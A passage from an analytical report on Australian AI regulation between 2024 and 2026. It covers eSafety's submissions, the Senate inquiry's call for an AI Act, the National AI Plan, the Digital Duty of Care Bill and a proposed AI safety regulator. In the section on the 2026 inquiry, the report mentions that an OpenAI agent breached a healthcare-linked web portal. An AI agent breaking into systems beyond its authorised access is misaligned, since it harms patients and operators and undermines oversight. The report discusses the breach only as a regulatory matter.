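The industry's version of option 2 was also much narrower than eSafety's, so the government could have chosen that option and still disappointed one of its two groups of supporters. AIIA wanted the framework to rest on principles and outcomes "rather than explicit legislation", with technical standards supplying the detail. It opposed mandatory third-party audits and the automatic high-risk label for general-purpose models. eSafety asked for a broader idea of safety, but AIIA wanted to call a system high-risk only when there was a clear and imminent threat of harm. Under that test, a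 company could plausibly argue that an image generator was not high-risk until someone was about to misuse it.

### The Senate committee chooses an AI Act

While the department consulted, a Senate committee ran its own inquiry into the adoption of AI. DP-REG wrote to the committee in 2024, before the department had published the three options, so the letter does not comment on them. DP-REG repeated its 2023 preference for using and strengthening existing frameworks, and otherwise mostly described what each regulator was doing. The most concrete news in eSafety's part of the letter was its action against an Australian adult who was creating deepfake image-based abuse.

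The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was due to report in September. According to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*, it postponed the report to 26 November to consider the effect of generative AI on the American election. The first recommendation in its report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), went against the regulators by calling for dedicated, whole-of-economy legislation on high-risk AI, in line with option 3. The committee also wanted the new law to combine principles with an open-ended list of high-risk uses that included general-purpose models by name.

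In *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* (Parliament of Australia), the second chapter of its report, the committee saw merit in options 2 and 3 but feared that some rights and protections would "fall through the cracks" if Parliament reformed one area of law at a time. It also argued for an AI Act because AI is developing so quickly that Parliament might otherwise have to keep updating many separate laws. eSafety had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same speed of development. The committee's argument is stronger where a new development in AI affects many fields at once, but eSafety's approach works better where the problem belongs to one field and the regulator can amend its own code.

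The committee accepted that an AI Act could duplicate existing rules and said the Act's design should minimise this. It concluded that wider coverage, efficiency and consistency with other countries outweighed the risk.

The committee did not answer the regulators directly. Its chapter on regulation cites neither eSafety nor DP-REG, and neither name appears in the full report's list of abbreviations. The committee did draw on other responses to the department's consultation, including those of the Law Council and the Tech Council. The chapter shows no sign that the committee examined eSafety's argument, so its recommendation is poor evidence that the argument failed under scrutiny. The regulators may share the blame, because their letter mainly described their work.

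Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, made a similar argument to the committee. She said that discrimination law already covered new technology, and that Australia should adapt existing laws before writing specific rules for any gaps. Her evidence makes the hiring example less one-sided, because a rejected applicant would probably rely on discrimination law. But the committee observed that support for adapting existing laws came particularly from the big technology companies, whose evasive answers had annoyed it. Citing eSafety or DP-REG would have shown that regulators with no product to sell had reached a similar view.

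The committee's two members from the Coalition, then in opposition, dissented. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds would accept an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. DP-REG had recommended a similar order of steps in 2023. But McGrath and Reynolds were mainly concerned that an AI Act would reduce productivity, and they relied on evidence from business and governance groups rather than from the regulators.

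The independent senator David Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, supported all the committee's recommendations but thought it had not gone far enough. He urged the government to introduce guardrails legislation in the next sitting period. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the committee on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the report.

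## From the Productivity Commission to a proposed AI regulator, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission proposed that the government pause its work on the mandatory guardrails, look for gaps in existing laws first, and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. The four regulators had made a similar recommendation in 2023, so the Commission already agreed with much of eSafety's case when eSafety replied in September.

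### Safety as a help to growth

eSafety argued to the Productivity Commission that safeguards are good for productivity because people take up products they trust, companies can compete on safety features, and online harm makes people less productive. eSafety also had survey data showing that 42% of children aged 10 to 17 living in Australia had used generative AI.

eSafety gave no figures for its economic claim. The claim is plausible for a chatbot sold to schools, where one scandal could lose the developer its customers. It is much less plausible for a nudify app, whose customers pay for the harmful feature. eSafety wanted the argument to support a strong Online Safety Act, but if safeguards build trust in AI, that is also a reason for mandatory guardrails in banking and hiring.

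eSafety criticised technology-specific regulation more bluntly than it had in 2024, telling the Commission that such regulation "has generally proved ineffective and cumbersome". It gave no examples. As in 2024, eSafety's own rules for generative AI, which the same submission presented as useful tools, were evidence against this claim.

eSafety's opposition to an AI Act had not changed since October 2024, and nor had most of its reasons. What had gone was any mention of the framework law it had then supported in principle. It now advised the government to review existing frameworks and strengthen them where it found gaps, "rather than pursue a standalone legislative approach specific to AI". The regulators' advice in 2023 had included a third step, considering a separate regime for AI, and eSafety left that out too.

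This is a real but modest shift. eSafety never withdrew its support for a framework law, and could still have seen one as a way to strengthen existing laws, since it would operate through them. But the Productivity Commission was proposing to stop work on the guardrails that the framework law would have contained, and eSafety did not defend them.

### The government drops the guardrails

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and did not go ahead with the mandatory guardrails. The plan's three goals are to capture the economic opportunity of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. On safety, the government chose to keep relying on existing laws and to adapt them as problems appeared.

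The Australian Government confirmed this on 1 April 2026 in its response to the Senate committee that had called for an AI Act. It grouped the committee's recommendations by theme and answered them together, so it never directly accepted or rejected the call for a dedicated law. The response doesn't mention the mandatory guardrails. The government consulted eSafety and other agencies on the response, and the result was very close to what eSafety had advised in September.

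The main new body was the Australian AI Safety Institute, with funding of A$29.8 million over four years. It tests the most advanced models and advises ministers and regulators, but the government said it "will not be a regulator". For example, it could tell eSafety that a model readily produces abuse material, but it could not make the developer fix the model.

The government had ended up closest to the first of the three options from 2024, amending laws one at a time. The industry department had expected that approach to be slow and patchy, and the response gives some support to that forecast. Parliament had already extended the criminal law to sexual deepfakes, and a review of AI in healthcare was finished, but changes to workplace safety law were still pending a separate review.

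The most concrete change for a job applicant rejected by an algorithm is in privacy law. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. The guardrails would have gone further, requiring a company to tell the applicant about the AI and provide a way to challenge the result.

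Online safety law was also changing, but slowly. The independent review of the Online Safety Act reached the government in October 2024 with 67 recommendations. The review found, as the Office of Impact Analysis summarises it, that the framework had not kept pace with rapid changes online. The government committed to a digital duty of care a month later. It did not release its response to the review until 14 April 2026, according to the Australian Government's May 2026 issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*. eSafety had argued that existing frameworks suit a fast-moving technology. That is true of codes, which eSafety can have redrafted in months, but amending the Act was taking years.

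### A new inquiry and a different kind of harm

In August 2026, Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In September, the public learned that in June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system.

On 12 October, before its final report, the committee sent early advice to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to the committee and said the company would support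 mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

eSafety's tools were poorly suited to the breach. Its complaints schemes deal with harmful material, and the breach had left no abusive image to remove. The privacy regulator might have had an interest in any patient data involved, but none of the four regulators in DP-REG was responsible for testing an AI agent's behaviour before release.

eSafety's own evidence was about more familiar problems. Inman Grant was due to appear on 20 October, and The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) reported that morning on eSafety's submission. It described teenage boys making sexualised deepfakes of girls from publicly available photographs, and a school-based reporting system that eSafety had helped to introduce in response. It also warned that abusive partners could use AI for impersonation or financial abuse, and that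 victims might turn to chatbots instead of people trained to help them.

In the submission, eSafety wrote that a face swap, fake dance video or cruel meme can cause deep distress without being sexual. It conceded that unless such material meets the threshold of one of its complaints schemes, it "may be unable to seek its removal". The gap already existed in 2023, but eSafety was now describing it to Parliament as a limit on what it could do. Some limit is probably right, since a regulator that could remove any embarrassing fake could also remove a lot of satire.

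eSafety also reported its best enforcement result on AI so far. After it took action against several nudify services, eight of the most widely used had either left Australia or brought in age restrictions and stricter standards. That is more than the three departures it announced in June, but the total includes services that stayed and may still make fake nudes for adult customers. The Queenslander did not give the split, or say how many smaller services remained.

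The newspaper reported eSafety's view that guardrails to limit AI's harms must take priority. It did not report any eSafety position on a new AI law or regulator, and "guardrails" does not necessarily mean the ten guardrails the government had dropped.

### What the digital duty of care asks of AI services

The government introduced the Digital Duty of Care Bill on 15 October, five days before the hearing. The bill amends the Online Safety Act, so it is the clearest example yet of the approach eSafety had recommended since 2023. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the draft released for consultation in September, sets out how the duty works, though Parliament later changed some details.

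The draft covers the kinds of services that the Act already regulated and adds a category for AI. A service falls into the new category if users can generate material with AI and then share it through another online service, such as a social network. Whoever provides the service, or controls it from day to day, must ensure a "safe online environment" so far as is reasonably practicable. That means protecting adults from seriously harmful material and conduct. Children must also be protected from a longer list of harms, including pornography and bullying, and from certain design features.

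What is reasonably practicable depends on how likely and severe the harm is, what the company knows or ought to know about it, and what the company could do to reduce it. Cost and privacy also matter. The developer of an image generator could therefore argue that a particular filter costs far too much for the risk it removes, but would struggle to claim it didn't know that people use such tools to make fake nudes.

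The company must also assess its risks in writing at least once a year, and again before any change to the service that could introduce new risks. It must record how well it expects its safety measures to work and why, keep the assessment for six years, and give it to eSafety within 30 days if asked.

This goes some way towards the ex ante oversight that the regulators requested in 2023. A company adding image generation to an existing chatbot, for example, would have to assess the risks before switching the feature on. But it would carry out the assessment itself and wouldn't need eSafety's approval. The draft doesn't expressly require a company to assess a completely new service before launch, although the general duty would apply once Australians could use it. A developer that only supplies its model to other businesses might also fall outside the duty if it neither provides nor controls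 the final service.

The draft changes enforcement more. The Basic Online Safety Expectations only let eSafety demand reports. Under the draft, if a company is breaching the duty, eSafety can direct it to take specified action, and the company faces a penalty if it refuses. Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms* notes that approved researchers would also get access to data, which would make regulators less dependent on what companies choose to disclose.

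eSafety has a separate power over nudify apps. If it is satisfied that an app or website was designed or is used mainly to generate fake nudes, it can order app stores and search engines to remove the app, links to it and advertising for it. They have 24 hours to comply, unless eSafety allows longer.

The order goes to the app store or search engine, so a website would stay online for anyone who knew its address. The power also would not cover a general-purpose image model, because fake nudes would be a small part of what people make with it, so eSafety would have to rely on the duty of care. The September draft did not list fake nudes as seriously harmful material, but the list included them by the time the government introduced the bill, according to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026). That closes the gap that eSafety's existing standard had left for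 fake nudes of adults.

The House of Representatives added a provision on companion chatbots. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* describes an amendment by the independent MP Kate Chaney, which the government supported. Services must protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships, but children may still use chatbots. Including a technology-specific rule in a technology-neutral Act is fairly sensible here, because this harm would be hard to describe without mentioning the chatbot.

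The new regime has a drawback that eSafety did not anticipate in its earlier submissions. According to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), it replaces the industry codes and standards as well as the Basic Online Safety Expectations. In 2024, eSafety had cited these "existing guardrails" as a reason not to pass an AI Act. The draft lets eSafety publish guidelines on meeting the duty and set requirements for risk assessments, but companies can ignore guidelines more easily than a standard with specific duties for generative AI. The regime's effect will depend largely on how willing eSafety is to take companies to court over a general duty, and on how judges interpret that duty.

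### Objections to the bill, and eSafety's replies

Most of the opposition was about speech, with little about AI. At a Senate hearing on the bill, Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap warned that platforms would censor widely to avoid liability (Stan, 2026, *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill*). In *Digital Duty of Care*, the Queensland Council for Civil Liberties similarly argued that the duty would hand censorship to private companies, which would remove legitimate material whenever in doubt.

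Inman Grant told senators on 10 November that she had seen no sign of companies over-censoring, "particularly over the past two years". She said they were trying to show users as much content as possible regardless of harm, and that most excessive removals came from automated moderation that no human had checked.

Her evidence is relevant but not conclusive, because those two years came before the duty existed and the critics were predicting what companies would do when they faced much larger fines. A company that became nervous about liability would also probably use more automated moderation.

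She conceded more on the wording. If lawmakers thought the bill too vague, she said, a narrower definition of harmful content would help her office enforce it. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, had complained of broad definitions in the bill in *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*. They also saw a threat to encryption and expected that a private right to sue would lead to frivolous lawsuits.

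The government had already narrowed the bill somewhat. The September draft would have let the communications minister add new kinds of harm by regulation, but the government removed that power after a backlash. It also listed excluded material, such as journalism, academic research and entertainment, which The Point says platforms have no obligation to suppress.

In the Senate, where the government lacked a majority, the bill became tougher. A deal with the Greens on 24 November raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reported that the deal also gave people harmed by online services a right to sue for damages. This could allow the colleague in the nudify example to get compensation, which a removal order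 does not provide.

The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23, and the House gave final approval on 25 November by 97 to 43. Under the September draft's timetable, the power over nudify apps starts the day after royal assent, and the duty of care and the repeal of the codes take effect 12 months later. If the final Act keeps that timetable, the duty will not apply to AI companies until late 2027. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, so there may be little time to see whether it works.

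### The proposed AI safety regulator

On 10 November, the same day Inman Grant defended the duty of care, Albanese announced plans for mandatory AI safety and security protections and an AI safety regulator. The OpenAI breach most likely prompted the announcement, since the committee had written to Albanese about the breach four weeks earlier.

This was a sharp change from April, when the government had stressed that its new AI body would not regulate anyone. By late November the Joint Select Committee also backed the regulator. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee's final report contained more than 40 recommendations, including the AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI as it develops. The committee also wanted payment for Australian creators whose work trains AI models, with penalties for companies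 that did not comply. For workplaces, it asked the government only to encourage employers to consult staff before introducing AI tools.

The announcement's label and the committee's support don't make clear which companies the regulator would cover, or where its work would stop and eSafety's begin. The words "safety and security", and the committee's October letter, suggest a focus on advanced models and the companies that build them. A regulator with that remit would be responsible for checking whether an AI agent is likely to break into a health portal, which eSafety had never been able to do. It would do less for the rejected job applicant, unless the government gave it the wider remit of the economy-wide AI regulator proposed in 2024.

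One workable division would make eSafety responsible for what AI systems show people or help them make, and the new regulator responsible for what the systems do and how dangerous they could become. Some cases would still fall under both. If a chatbot helped a user plan a terrorist attack, eSafety could treat it as a breach of the duty of care, while the AI regulator could treat it as a failure of the model's safeguards. eSafety warned of this kind of duplication in 2024. The government would need to write a rule for which regulator acts first.

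eSafety has an obvious stake in that rule, but Stan's account of the 10 November hearing includes no comment from Inman Grant on the new regulator, and there is no reported eSafety response to the proposal. The committee's recommendations are not law, and the government has yet to respond to them.
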